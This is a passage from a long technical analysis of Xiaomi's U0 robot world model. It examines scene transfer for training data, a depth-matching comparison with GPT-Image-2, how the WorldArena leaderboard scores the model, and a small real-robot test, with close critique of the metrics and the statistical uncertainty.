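| Background | Laboratory wall with shelves | Kitchen wall with shelves | Distance of the wall, position of the shelves |
| Irrelevant objects | White mug | Blue enamel mug | Size and position of the mug |
| Target objects | Grey towel | Grey towel | Shape and position of the towel |
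| Lighting | Bright white light from above | Dim orange light from the left | Nothing |

The five parts are not fully independent, because all of them except lighting have to fit the same depth maps. An engineer can turn the white mug blue, but a request for an empty table would contradict the mug's shape in the depth maps. U0 was not trained to resolve such conflicts, because the description and depth maps in each training example came from the same picture and therefore agreed, apart from labelling errors.

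To generate varied data for the robots, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-VL write the new descriptions. For each recording, it received the original description and the depth maps, presumably so that its suggestions would fit the shapes already there. It wrote 1,000 alternatives for each part that the team wanted to vary, and a program combined them at random. With three parts, this gives

$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

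possible scenes. It is unclear whether the team varied three parts or four. The text of the report states that Qwen3-VL wrote alternatives for everything except the target objects, which would include the irrelevant objects and raise the total to a trillion. A figure caption names only the background, workspace and lighting.

Whether there are a billion or a trillion possible combinations makes little practical difference, because the team generated only about 40 hours of new recordings per task. If each recording lasted a minute and used one random scene from a shared pool of descriptions, the 2,400 recordings would use about 91% of the 1,000 lighting descriptions, but only 0.00024% of a billion combinations.

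Combining tablecloths, lighting and walls at random may well be enough to stop the policy from relying on one particular tablecloth. They only have to vary independently of the movement and of one another, and random combination achieves this even with a tiny sample. Some of the resulting scenes are odd, such as evening sunlight in a windowless storeroom, but they do no harm if the objects stay in place.

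The number of descriptions also overstates the variety of the pictures. In a set of 1,000 lighting descriptions, many are probably near-synonyms, and U0 may draw "soft warm light" and "gentle amber light" in the same way. Li and colleagues show very different results and write that none of the combinations appeared in U0's training data, but they don't measure how much the pictures differ. They applied the method to four tasks, one of which, packing a phone, is not in their robot test.

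### The test against GPT-Image-2

Li and colleagues tested transfer on 300 scenes. Each consisted of a description, a depth map for every camera and the original colour images, which served as references for scoring. The description stayed close to the original in 150 easy scenes and required substantial new content in 150 hard ones. U0 and GPT-Image-2 both had to generate a set of matching views.

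A program then compared each generated image with the original view from the same camera:

| Measure | GPT-Image-2, easy | U0, easy | GPT-Image-2, hard | U0, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth error, SI-RMSE (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Pixels with roughly correct depth | 53% | 80% | 53% | 78% |
| Edge match, F1 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Segmentation overlap, mIoU | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.74 |

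To measure depth error, the program estimates depth in both the generated and the original image. SI-RMSE, or scale-invariant root mean square error, ignores a difference that affects the whole picture equally, such as everything appearing 10% farther away. The usual formula is

$$\text{SI-RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_i - \bar d\,\big)^2}, \qquad d_i = \ln D_i - \ln D_i^{*}.$$

For pixel $i$, $D_i$ is the depth in the generated image and $D_i^{*}$ the depth in the original. The average of all $n$ differences is $\bar d$. If Li and colleagues used this formula, an error of 0.14 means that a typical pixel is about 15% too near or too far, and 0.40 means about 49%. The second row of the table counts pixels whose two depths differ by a factor of less than 1.25.

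Segmentation overlap is more relevant to grasping. Software finds the described objects in both images and outlines each one. The overlap is the area the two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover. If a rectangular object of width $w$ shifts sideways by a distance $d$, the overlap is $(w-d)/(w+d)$. For a box eight centimetres wide, U0's score of 0.76 would correspond to a shift of about 1.1 centimetres, and GPT-Image-2's score of 0.41 to about 3.3 centimetres. These distances are only illustrations, because a changed outline or a segmentation error also lowers the score.

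The edge measure uses the Canny method, which marks sharp changes in brightness. F1 combines the share of edges in the new image that match the original with the share of original edges that reappear. U0's score of 0.21 is low, but a perfect score would be a bad sign, because changing the surroundings should change the edges. Replacing a checked tablecloth with a plain one should remove hundreds of edges, and new shadows should add others.

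People also compared the results side by side. Xiaomi reports that U0 won 82.0% of the comparisons on easy scenes and 79.3% on hard ones. The margin of error is about six percentage points in each group, so the difference between them could be chance. U0's lead is much larger than in scene generation, where it won 62.0% and 68.5%. One would expect this if U0's main advantage is fitting pictures to a given geometry, because the models receive depth maps only in transfer. Xiaomi describes the two models as comparable at following the text.

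### How much the comparison shows

The test gave U0 a large advantage. U0 had trained on the same task, turning depth maps from robot cameras into colour images, and Li and colleagues took the test maps from the same sources as the training data. They don't say whether they had kept those recordings out of training. GPT-Image-2 is a general image model, and nothing suggests that OpenAI trained it to match depth maps from a robot's wrist camera.

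The test also apparently gave GPT-Image-2 only the depth maps and the text, so it had to rebuild the robot, the objects and the room from grey shapes. An engineer who wanted a new tablecloth would most naturally give it the original photographs and ask it to change the cloth. The results show that GPT-Image-2 is a poor substitute for U0 when both work from depth maps, but the test did not measure how well it would edit the original recordings.

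As in scene generation, the team did not compare U0 with Emu3.5, which could already generate a picture to match a depth map, or with another kind of model trained on the same recordings. The test is therefore good evidence that specialised training helps, but it gives little evidence on whether U0's design is the best for transfer.

Another weakness of the automatic measures is that they compare each result with the original picture, although the edited description specifies something different. A model that ignored the new text and reproduced the original picture would score best on all of them. The human comparison takes the new text into account, but it gives a single verdict on geometry and text together.

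U0's own scores are also hard to interpret, because the team gives no realistic upper limit. In its easy images, a fifth of the pixels have a depth that is off by a factor of 1.25 or more. Some of this error probably comes from the depth estimator, which can give different depths for the same shape under new light or on a patterned cloth. Li and colleagues could have estimated the upper limit by photographing one arrangement of objects on two tablecloths and scoring one photograph against the other. If the photographs also scored only 80%, U0 would be nearly perfect on this measure, but if they scored 98%, its errors would be a serious concern for any task that requires a precise grasp.

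### What a depth map leaves out

Li and colleagues acknowledge that estimated depth can cause visible errors and limits control over textures and local details. U0 cannot detect mistakes in the depth map. If the estimator merges an earbud with its case, U0 may draw a case with no earbud, even though the robot still reaches for one in the recorded actions. Glass and polished metal are particularly risky because other objects are visible through them or reflected in them, and an estimator can easily give the depth of those objects instead of the surface.

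Thin objects are difficult even for an accurate estimator. Suppose a head camera is 80 centimetres above a table and the map has 256 levels of brightness, with the brightest reserved for objects 50 centimetres away. The upper surface of a towel five millimetres thick then differs from the table by

$$\frac{1}{0.795} - \frac{1}{0.8} \approx 0.008,$$

which is about one level of brightness. The tokenizer, which also has to compress the depth map, could easily lose so faint an edge. U0 would know from the text that there is a grey towel, but not exactly where it ends. The wrist cameras see the edge more clearly because they are closer.

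Colour and texture sometimes carry information that shape does not. A rounded earphone case can look much the same from the front and the back, apart from a small hinge or a light. If U0 draws the hinge on the wrong side, the recorded demonstration will show the robot trying to open the case from the back. Li and colleagues list misjudging the case's orientation among the typical failures in their robot test, although they don't attribute it to the generated images.

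For the same reason, the target objects stay the same only in their description. U0 redraws the grey towel from its shape and the words "grey towel", so the shade, weave and stitching can differ from the real one. This may help a policy handle other grey towels, but it could hurt performance if the robot has to recognise a particular label or button.

A team could filter some bad images using the measures from the 300-scene test, for example by rejecting any image in which a target object overlaps too little with the original. Li and colleagues don't mention such a check on the recordings they generated. As the next step, they propose editing the camera images directly. 凤凰网 reports that U0's successor, U1, takes colour images and an instruction as input.

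### From single moments to whole recordings

U0 appears to redraw a recording one moment at a time. Each transfer example in its training data contains the views from a single moment. Xiaomi's September model card, *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0*, lists transfer only for the models that generate individual observations, not for the Sequence versions that handle video. At 512 by 512 pixels, the context window fits at most five moments, because the three depth maps and three new images for each moment take 6,144 tokens.

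As a result, nothing ensures that the new surroundings stay the same throughout a recording. The depth maps keep the objects in place, and the team can use the same description for every picture. But "a cloth with a leaf pattern" fits many different cloths, and U0 isn't given the one it drew a second earlier. The leaves could change shape or move from one picture to the next, and the tiles on the wall behind the robot could change too. Li and colleagues show selected frames from redrawn recordings rather than continuous video, and they report no measure of consistency over time. They also don't describe any technique for reducing such changes, such as giving U0 the previous picture as an additional reference.

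This inconsistency probably did little harm to the policy in the robot test. π0.5 chose its movements without seeing earlier pictures, so a cloth that changed between moments only added variety to its training. Since each moment is a separate training example, a team could also save computing time by redrawing one moment per second and pairing it with the full sequence of movements that followed.

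A policy that takes several recent pictures as input would be more vulnerable. It might use the change between two pictures to estimate how fast an object is moving, and a shifting pattern could look like motion. A video model trained on the redrawn recordings would also be affected, because it would learn that tablecloths change by themselves.

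## Predicting video of a robot at work, and the WorldArena ranking

Transfer changes the surroundings of a recorded movement but adds no new movements. U0 has two tasks that could add them, because they start from one observation and generate what happens next. The step-by-step task shows a whole job in a few pictures, while the video task shows a few seconds in more detail. Both require the Sequence weights that Xiaomi released in September.

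### Steps and frames

In the step-by-step task, U0 receives an instruction and the first images from the robot's cameras. It writes a subtask, generates images of what the cameras should see once the robot has completed it, and then writes the next subtask. For "pack the box", the first subtask might be "put the charger in the box", followed by images showing the charger inside. These images stay in the context, so U0 can use them to identify what remains to be packed.

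Li and colleagues included this task to teach the model how a long job breaks down into steps. They don't report testing the model's plans. The closest evidence is BAAI's comparison of Emu3.5 with Google's image model, in which no robot carried out the steps.

In the video task, U0 continues a first frame with 15 to 25 more. The training clips have three frame rates, so the same number of frames can cover very different periods:

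| Frames per second | 15 frames last | 25 frames last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 3 | 5 seconds | 8.3 seconds |
| 5 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |

The slow clips show how a task progresses, and the fast ones show how the gripper and the objects interact. If a gripper takes half a second to close, a clip at one frame per second may miss the closing, while a clip at five frames per second would show it in two or three frames.

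### Planned movements as silhouettes

When U0 is given only an instruction, it has to choose the movement as well as predict its result. "Put the cup on the plate" allows many paths, and the model may draw any of them. A developer who wants to see the result of a particular movement has to supply that movement. U0 has no input for joint angles, so a program converts the movement's joint angles into pictures. This method is called action guidance.

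The program needs the planned joint angles, the position of the camera and a URDF file, which lists a robot's parts, their shapes and the joints that connect them. From these it calculates where each part would be at every moment and fills in the area that the robot would cover in the camera image. In simplified form, the silhouette for frame $k$ is

$$M_k = \{\operatorname{proj}\big(K(RX + d)\big) : X \in S(q_k)\}.$$

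$q_k$ is the planned joint state, and $S(q_k)$ is the set of all points on the robot's body in that posture. The other symbols mean the same as in the formula for matching camera views, with $d$ in place of $t$. U0 receives the silhouettes after the first frame and generates video to match them. It still has to predict whether the gripper catches the cup and where the cup goes.

This format works for any robot with a URDF file and requires no change to the network, but it depends on accurate camera positions. Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar method in *GreenWAM*, a report on a competing world model from the Russian company Sber. That method draws each gripper as a marker in the camera image. They point out that it needs exact calibration for every view because a humanoid's head and wrist cameras move. Their other objection, that markers can't show finger joints, doesn't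 apply to a full silhouette as long as the fingers are visible. A silhouette's main weakness is that it has no depth. From a camera above the table, a gripper touching a cup and one a few centimetres above it have almost the same outline.

Sidorov and colleagues tested whether their own model follows a planned movement by changing the size of that movement. They kept the first frame the same and multiplied the planned displacement by 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. At zero, the robot should stand still, and the generated video had less than a fifth of its usual motion. A model that had only learned what robots usually do would have moved the arm anyway. Li and colleagues report no such test for U0 and rely on WorldArena, which includes one measure of how closely the arm follows the recorded path.

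### How WorldArena scores a video

WorldArena is a public benchmark and leaderboard for world models of robots. Shang, Li and colleagues introduced it in the paper *WorldArena* in February 2026. Tsinghua University in Beijing leads the project, with partners in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States. The benchmark uses recordings from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator in which a two-armed robot performs 50 tasks such as stacking blocks. A model receives the first frame of a recording it has not seen, along with an instruction or the robot's actions, and generates the rest of the video.

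The benchmark originally had 16 measures in six groups. The comparison in *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* has 15, without "action following", which checks whether different instructions lead to different videos. Each measure runs from 0 to 100, and the overall EWMScore is their plain mean:

$$\text{EWMScore} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15} m_k$$

U0's 15 scores add up to 1,104.67, which gives 73.64. According to 辛, Xiaomi entered the model anonymously as UNIS, and it ranked first of 126 models on 15 July 2026. SisyphusWorld was second with 73.06:

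| Group | Measure | U0 | SisyphusWorld | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | Image quality | 53.94 | 45.57 | +8.37 |
| | Aesthetic quality | 40.79 | 38.38 | +2.41 |
| | Similarity to real videos (JEPA) | 90.60 | 96.58 | −5.98 |
| Motion quality | Dynamic degree | 73.70 | 76.27 | −2.57 |
| | Flow score | 86.02 | 99.82 | −13.80 |
| | Motion smoothness | 95.51 | 91.42 | +4.09 |
| Content consistency | Subject | 79.05 | 82.11 | −3.06 |
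| | Background | 86.44 | 86.52 | −0.08 |
| | Pixel-level texture | 2.13 | 5.69 | −3.56 |
| Physics adherence | Interaction quality | 87.30 | 71.98 | +15.32 |
| | Trajectory accuracy | 41.89 | 44.58 | −2.69 |
| 3D accuracy | Depth accuracy | 85.25 | 94.85 | −9.60 |
| | Perspective | 98.84 | 90.34 | +8.50 |
| Controllability | Instruction following | 93.86 | 82.68 | +11.18 |
| | Semantic alignment | 89.35 | 89.18 | +0.17 |

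The differences add up to 8.70 points, or 0.58 when divided by 15. A model could close the gap by gaining nine points on a single measure.

### Where the lead comes from

U0 owes its first place to the three measures that an AI judge scores: interaction quality, perspective and instruction following. It leads SisyphusWorld by 35 points in total on these three and trails by 26.3 in total on the other twelve. U0 averages 68.72 on those twelve, compared with 70.91 for SisyphusWorld.

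The judge is Qwen3-VL-8B, a small vision-language model. It receives a sample of frames with the instruction and marks each quality from 1 to 5. For interaction quality, 1 means objects pass through the robot or each other, and 5 means the video looks just like real robot manipulation. Examples from Shang and colleagues suggest that the software multiplies the mark by 20. If so, U0's average mark is about 4.4, compared with 3.6 for SisyphusWorld.

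That is a clear difference, but it may have little to do with accurate movement. Sidorov and colleagues compared the judge's marks for their own model's videos with the measured trajectory accuracy and found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05). The marks for instruction following and interaction quality were more closely related to how attractive the video looked, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.32. These correlations come only from videos by Sber's model, which does relatively poorly with the judge, so its developers have a reason to look for faults. Still, 67 models, half of those on the leaderboard, scored higher on interaction quality than the original recordings, in which the simulator had computed every contact, so that measure can't be a good guide to physical accuracy.

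The judge could also favour U0 slightly because a larger model from the same Qwen3-VL family generated the descriptions in U0's training data, though other entrants may have used similar models.

Trajectory accuracy is more relevant to training data, because the arm in the video has to move as the action labels indicate. To measure it, software finds the robot arm in every frame and marks the centre of its outline. Dynamic time warping then matches the generated path with the recorded one, allowing for differences in timing, and the score is inversely proportional to the remaining distance. U0 scores 41.89, the lowest of the five models that Li and colleagues compare in detail, and DexWorldEngine scores the highest, 51.41. If errors were similar across clips, U0's arm would be about 23% farther from the correct path than DexWorldEngine's. Among the top ten models on Xiaomi's project page,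 only NoxWM and LeviosaWM score lower than U0.

This is a disappointing result for a model that receives the planned movement as silhouettes.

### Scoring higher than the original recordings

Sidorov and colleagues also ran the original recordings through WorldArena's software. The recordings scored 67.23, 6.41 points below U0. A model that reproduced every recording perfectly would therefore have ranked well below first place in July.

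The main reason is that the three motion measures mostly reward movement, whether or not it matches the recording. The flow score, for example, averages how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next. The recordings scored 12.50 and U0 scored 86.02, which correspond to average shifts of roughly 1.2 pixels per frame in the recordings and 7.7 in U0's videos.

U0 didn't necessarily exaggerate the robot's movements. RoboTwin records 16.67 frames per second, while U0 was trained on clips with at most five. At those rates, the same movement covers at least 3.3 times as much distance between frames. Larger images can also raise the flow score because it measures movement in pixels. Li and colleagues don't give the frame rate or image size of their entry, so the cause remains unclear. Of the 127 entries, 113 had a higher flow score than the recordings, so most competitors benefited in the same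 way.

Sidorov and colleagues therefore apply a rule from the benchmark's second version, WorldArena 2.0. It limits each motion score to the level of the recordings, so that extra movement earns nothing. By their calculation, this lowers U0 from 73.64 to 63.65, just below BWM-Fast at 63.80. Applying the same rule to the rest of Li and colleagues' table changes the order further:

| Model | Published score | With motion scores capped | Without the three judged measures | Trajectory accuracy |
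|---|---|---|---|---|
| U0 | 73.64 | 63.65 | 68.72 | 41.89 |
| SisyphusWorld | 73.06 | 62.25 | 70.91 | 44.58 |
| BWM-Fast | 72.71 | 63.80 | 68.62 | 44.89 |
| SACWM | 72.67 | 62.58 | 70.32 | 46.95 |
| DexWorldEngine | 72.66 | 63.83 | 68.22 | 51.41 |

With the cap, DexWorldEngine, BWM-Fast and U0 are within 0.2 points of each other, too close to name a winner. The capped scores are upper limits, because the proper method applies the cap to each video separately and the leaderboard gives only averages. The cap benefits Sber, whose model loses only 0.05 points and scores 63.31. But it comes from WorldArena's organisers, who adopted it after finding that models reached abnormally high motion scores without predicting the movement any better.

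The score of the original recordings is not a strict upper limit either. *CtrlWAM* (2026), a paper on another world model, also tested the recordings and notes that they have a lower resolution than the videos its model generates. A model can therefore legitimately score higher than the recordings on image quality. The difference in resolution doesn't explain U0's motion scores, which also exceed those of the recordings. This excess adds about ten points to U0's total.

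By October 2026, the leaderboard for the first version of WorldArena had 127 entries, one more than in July, and U0's score was still 73.64. Newer work has begun to use WorldArena 2.0. *Innata-0* (2026), a November paper, reports a score of 67.63 on the 2.0 video test, the highest among the open models and published results it compares. That score isn't comparable with U0's, because the two versions have different scoring rules and Li and colleagues tested U0 only on the first.

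### Video quality and usefulness

The ranking measures only the videos, so it can't confirm U0's "effectiveness as a data engine", a source of training data for robots, though Li and colleagues write that it does. WorldArena has a separate data-engine test and two other tests of practical use, but *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* reports no results on any of the three.

In the data-engine test, a world model generates videos of a task, and an inverse dynamics model estimates the robot's actions from them. The team then trains π0.5 on 25 of these generated demonstrations and runs it 100 times in the simulator. Shang and colleagues tested six models on two tasks:

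| Training data for π0.5 | Adjust a bottle | Click a bell |
|---|---|---|
| None for these tasks | 2% | 5% |
| Original recordings | 77% | 66% |
| WoW | 45% | 71% |
| RoboMaster | 7% | 68% |
| Vidar | 13% | 53% |
| Wan 2.2 | 15% | 41% |
| TesserAct | 1% | 35% |
| Genie Envisioner | 7% | 21% |

Generated videos were nearly useless for the bottle, except those from WoW. For the bell, videos from two models did slightly better than the original recordings, but with 100 trials each, differences of two and five points could easily be chance. The bell is probably easier because the gripper only has to press it, while the bottle requires a secure grasp. A generated video can look convincing and still be a few millimetres off, which matters more for a grasp.

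A second test uses the world model in place of the simulator. Policies of different strengths act inside the generated video, and the team checks whether their success rates match those in the simulator. CtrlWorld, a world model that takes robot actions as input, tracked the differences between policies well, while Cosmos-Predict 2.5 was less reliable. Both overestimated how often the policies succeeded. Shang and colleagues suspect that the models had learned too much from successful recordings. U0 could have the same problem because its training included no failed attempts.

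In the remaining test, the world model plans the robot's movements directly. The six models succeeded in at most 20% of trials with the bottle and 35% with the bell, compared with 77% and 66% for π0.5 trained on the original recordings.

Shang and colleagues then compared these results with the overall video score. The score correlated strongly with human opinion of the videos (0.825), less with success as a data engine (0.600), and only weakly with success in planning (0.360). The researchers conclude that good-looking video doesn't guarantee a useful model. The last two correlations are rough estimates because those tests covered only six models, and even 0.600 could be chance. The data therefore give little reason to infer a model's usefulness from its video score, though they don't prove that the two are unrelated.

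*WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the benchmark to touch sensors and reports a similar mismatch. Genie Envisioner predicted the structure of the sensor images better than Vidar (0.456 against 0.278 on a similarity scale where 1 is perfect). Yet a robot using Genie Envisioner's predictions never inserted an HDMI plug, while one using Vidar's succeeded in 70% of trials.

Xiaomi could have entered U0 in the WorldArena Challenge's separate data-engine track, which is closer to the model's purpose. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Embodied World Model for Humanoid Robots Tops Industrial Data Engine Leaderboard* (2026) reports that WoW led that track in June, a month before U0's release. Outside laboratories can now run the tests themselves with the Sequence weights, but at the estimated 35 minutes per clip, a single H20 would take about 24 days to generate 1,000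 test videos.

### Continuing an invented scene

U0 can also generate a starting scene from text and then continue it as video. In one clip from Li and colleagues, a robot arm grasps a cup, lifts it and puts it down. In another, a person walks up to the table to watch the robot. In a third, a sheet of paper bends as the robot picks it up and lags slightly behind when the gripper moves sideways. These are attractive examples of what the model learned from ordinary images and robot recordings, but Xiaomi chose them, and the WorldArena test contained no scenes of this kind.

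An invented scene is also harder to control because it lacks the joint angles and camera position needed to draw silhouettes. In these examples, only an instruction guided U0, so the model determined the movement itself.

Errors can accumulate, not only because U0 generates the scene and the video separately but also because each new frame depends on the earlier ones. If a cup loses its handle in the fifth frame, the sixth will probably continue with a cup that has no handle. Suppose that each frame had a 2% chance of introducing a lasting error. The chance of at least one in a clip of 25 frames would be

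$$1 - 0.98^{25} \approx 40\%,$$

and in a one-minute video at five frames per second, with 300 frames, it would be over 99%. The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody has published U0's actual error rate. As a remedy, Li and colleagues suggest generating the scene and the video together.

The context window of 32,768 tokens also keeps clips short, especially with action guidance. A frame and a silhouette each take 1,024 tokens at 512 by 512 pixels. With one silhouette per generated frame, a clip with $n$ generated frames plus the first frame needs $2n + 1$ images. Fifteen generated frames take 31,744 tokens, leaving 1,024 for text. Twenty-five would take 52,224, so the images would have to be smaller. Adding two wrist cameras would triple the number of images.

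Li and colleagues hope that a longer window will allow videos of a minute or more. Even without silhouettes, one minute of video at five frames per second and the same image size would take about 307,000 tokens, more than nine times the current limit.

Sber's model avoids this by generating video in blocks of about seven seconds. For each block it receives the planned movement and only four earlier frames, taken from the start, the one-third point, the two-thirds point and the end of the video so far. Sidorov and colleagues used this method to generate clips of more than 20 seconds. The method keeps memory use low, but an object hidden in all four frames can change or disappear, and errors still carry over from one block to the next.

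## Whether the generated data made a real robot more reliable

Xiaomi's most direct evidence that U0 is useful comes from a test on a real robot. Li and colleagues trained the robot policy π0.5 with and without copies of its demonstrations that U0 had redrawn, then compared the two versions. With the copies, the robot got considerably further through its tasks on new tablecloths and under unfamiliar lighting, and about as far in the familiar laboratory. However, the test was small and did not show whether a much cheaper method would have helped as much.

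### Six policies and 108 trials

The team chose three tabletop tasks that are hard for different reasons. Storing earphones requires precise grasps, because the robot has to put two earbuds into their case and close the lid. Folding a towel is hard because the soft material lies differently each time. Packing four objects into a box and closing it requires a long sequence of steps.

For each task, the team trained two policies from the same general version of π0.5, using the same training settings. The original policy learned only from about 40 hours of demonstrations. The augmented policy learned from the same demonstrations plus about 40 hours of copies in which U0 had changed the backgrounds, lighting and textures. U0 did not run during the trials, so any benefit had to come from the training data.

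These copies came from transfer, one of U0's six tasks. Xiaomi calls them "style-transfer data" on its project page, although Li and colleagues name the scene generation pipeline in their account of the test. The robot test is therefore evidence for only the transfer task.

The robot had two arms made by ARX, each with six joints and a simple two-fingered gripper. Tests in familiar conditions used tablecloths from the demonstrations and normal laboratory lighting. Tests in new conditions used unfamiliar cloths, often with busier patterns or a different texture or shine, and low, coloured or disco lighting.

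Each task had three object layouts per condition, and each policy made three attempts at every layout:

$$3\ \text{tasks} \times 2\ \text{policies} \times 2\ \text{conditions} \times 3\ \text{layouts} \times 3\ \text{attempts} = 108.$$

Every score for a single task therefore comes from nine attempts, and every average from 27.

### The results

Li and colleagues measured task completion progress, which gives partial credit for an unfinished job:

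$$\text{Progress} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\ell_i}{K}$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts, $K$ is the number of milestones in the task, and $\ell_i$ is the number the robot completed, in order, on attempt $i$. Storing earphones has eight milestones, from grasping the case to putting it down closed. The descriptions of the other two tasks imply five each. For the box task, these are packing each of the four objects and closing the lid.

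Nine attempts at the earphone task offer 9 × 8 = 72 milestones, so the original policy's 30.6% in new conditions corresponds to 22 of 72. The other published percentages also match whole numbers:

| Task | Policy | Familiar conditions | New conditions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store earphones | Original | 76.4% (55 of 72) | 30.6% (22 of 72) | 45.8 |
| | Augmented | 81.9% (59 of 72) | 54.2% (39 of 72) | 27.7 |
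| Fold towel | Original | 100.0% (45 of 45) | 51.1% (23 of 45) | 48.9 |
| | Augmented | 100.0% (45 of 45) | 73.3% (33 of 45) | 26.7 |
| Pack box | Original | 66.7% (30 of 45) | 28.9% (13 of 45) | 37.8 |
| | Augmented | 64.4% (29 of 45) | 62.2% (28 of 45) | 2.2 |
| Average | Original | 81.0% | 36.9% | 44.1 |
| | Augmented | 82.1% | 63.2% | 18.9 |

In new conditions, the augmented policies did better than the original ones on all three tasks. When the cloth and lighting changed, the original policies' scores fell by an average of 44.1 points and the augmented policies' scores by 18.9, so U0's images more than halved the drop.

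Performance improved most on the box task, where the augmented policies completed only one fewer milestone in new conditions than in familiar ones, compared with 17 fewer for the original policies. Both augmented policies for the other tasks still lost more than 25 points. Those tasks may depend more on clear pictures, because an earbud is small and a towel's edge can blend into a similar tablecloth.

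In familiar conditions, the augmented policies completed four more milestones with the earphones and one fewer with the box. Li and colleagues attribute the slight decline to the policy using some of its training capacity on images that add nothing new about the familiar scene. That could happen, but chance alone could explain a difference of one milestone in 45.

### Progress and success

The abstract of *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* wrongly describes the rise from 36.9% to 63.2% as a higher "success rate". Li and colleagues measured only progress, according to the section on the experiment, and never report how many attempts the robot finished.

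The difference between progress and success rate matters to anyone who wants a robot to finish a job. With the earphones in new conditions, the augmented policy completed 39 milestones over nine attempts, which is 54.2% progress. The robot might have finished four attempts, stopped one step short on a fifth and failed at the start of the other four, for a success rate of 44%. Or it might have stopped after four or five milestones every time and never completely stored a pair of earphones, for a success rate of zero.

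The milestone counts do set an upper limit. If the robot completed $M$ milestones in total, it can't have finished more than $M/K$ attempts, rounded down:

| Task in new conditions | Original, most possible successes | Augmented, most possible successes |
|---|---|---|
| Store earphones | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Fold towel | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Pack box | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Total | 8 of 27 | 15 of 27 |

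The success rate in new conditions was thus at most 30% for the original policies and 56% for the augmented ones, so the figures in the abstract cannot be success rates. The true rates may be much lower than these limits, although Li and colleagues show pictures of augmented policies completely folding a towel and closing a fully packed box under coloured or patterned light.

In Xiaomi's later test of U1, policies in unfamiliar surroundings averaged 48.3% progress but only 11.1% success before the team added generated data, according to 凤凰网.

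Progress is still a reasonable measure for a small test. A policy that used to miss the first object and now packs three has improved, even if it never closes the lid, but a count of full successes would not show this. However, early errors lower the progress score more than late ones. A robot that fails to grasp the earphone case scores zero out of eight, however well it might have handled the earbuds. Better vision at the first step can therefore raise the score a lot.

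In press reports, 辛 and 雷峰网 correctly described the gain as one in progress, but both wrote that progress rose by 26.3%. It rose by 26.3 percentage points, from 36.9% to 63.2%, which is a 71% increase. A 26.3% increase would have raised it to only 46.6%, so these reports understated the result.

### How the robots failed

Li and colleagues show six typical failures, two from each task. In the earphone task, the robot failed to grasp an earbud under strongly coloured light, and it misjudged which way the case was facing. In the towel task, it couldn't find the towel's edges on a similar-looking cloth. In another attempt, it caught only part of the edge of a towel it had already folded and opened it again. In both box-task failures, the gripper reached for a spot of projected light.

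Reaching for the light is probably another shortcut learned from uniform recordings. In the demonstrations, a bright shape with a clear outline on the table was probably always an object. In U0's images, bright shapes are often unrelated to the recorded movement, so the policy has to rely on other cues, such as the object's form.

Both kinds of policy made such mistakes. According to Li and colleagues, the original policies more often got permanently stuck or did something they couldn't undo, while the augmented ones were more likely to recover after a brief wrong movement. A policy that receives only the current pictures can easily get stuck. If the gripper closes on a spot of light, the spot is still there a second later, so the policy receives almost the same pictures and makes almost the same movement again.

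The team gives no counts for any of these failures, so readers can't tell which ones U0's images reduced. The count for misjudging the earphone case would be especially interesting, because a depth map may not show U0 where the hinge is. The augmented policy might therefore confuse the case's front and back more often than the original policy, even though it did better overall.

Li and colleagues don't say whether a robot keeps credit for a folding milestone if the fold is later undone, as with the towel that came open again. They also don't report whether the people who scored the attempts knew which policy was running. That knowledge could influence borderline decisions, such as whether a towel counted as flat.

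### How much could be chance

With 27 attempts per average, the size of the gain is uncertain. The exact margin of error depends on how the individual scores varied, which Li and colleagues don't report. If they were spread evenly between no milestones and all of them, their variance would be about 0.11, and the 95% margin for the difference between the two averages would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.11}{27}+\frac{0.11}{27}} \approx 0.18.$$

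The true gain would then probably lie between 8 and 44 points. If most attempts either failed immediately or succeeded completely, the margin of error would be about 25 points, which would put the lower end of the range close to zero.

For a single task with nine attempts per policy, the first assumption gives a margin of about 30 points. Only the box task's gain of 33.3 points exceeds this. The gains of 23.6 points for the earphones and 22.2 for the towel could each be due to chance. The similar improvements across all three tasks are more convincing than any single result.

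These calculations treat every attempt as independent, which overstates the evidence. Xiaomi's project page shows three new scenes for each task, so the robot apparently faced nine unfamiliar scenes and tried each one three times. A spot of light beside the first object in one scene could spoil all three attempts by the same policy. More scenes would have been more informative than more attempts in the same ones.

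The team also appears to have trained each policy only once. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two policies trained on the same data can differ noticeably. In a simulator experiment in *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), retraining one recipe changed average success by 5.7 points and raised success at putting a book into a desk caddy by 32.5 points. Those policies were small and learned from only 15 demonstrations per task, so π0.5, with its broad earlier training, is probably more stable. But the 32.5-point change is almost as large as the biggest gain in Xiaomi's test, which was 33.3 points for the box.

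Chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the robot improved in all three tasks and the average gain is large. But the 26.3-point figure is much too uncertain to justify the decimal place.

### Whether the gain required U0

The augmented policies had twice as many hours of data as the original ones, but the extra hours contained no new movements, which makes the comparison fairer. If more data or longer training had made the policies much better in general, they should also have improved clearly in familiar conditions. The towel score couldn't rise above 100% in those conditions, but the earphone score rose by only about 5.5 points, and the box score fell slightly. On average, progress rose by 1.1 points in familiar conditions and 26.3 in new ones, which suggests that the gain came from the variety of the images.

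It doesn't follow that the variety had to come from a model with 34 billion parameters. Li and colleagues compared U0's images only with no added images at all. Several other comparisons would have been more informative:

| Training data for one task | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| 20 hours of demonstrations and 20 hours of altered copies | Whether the gain remains with equal amounts of data |
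| 40 hours of demonstrations with random changes of colour and brightness | Whether a generator is necessary |
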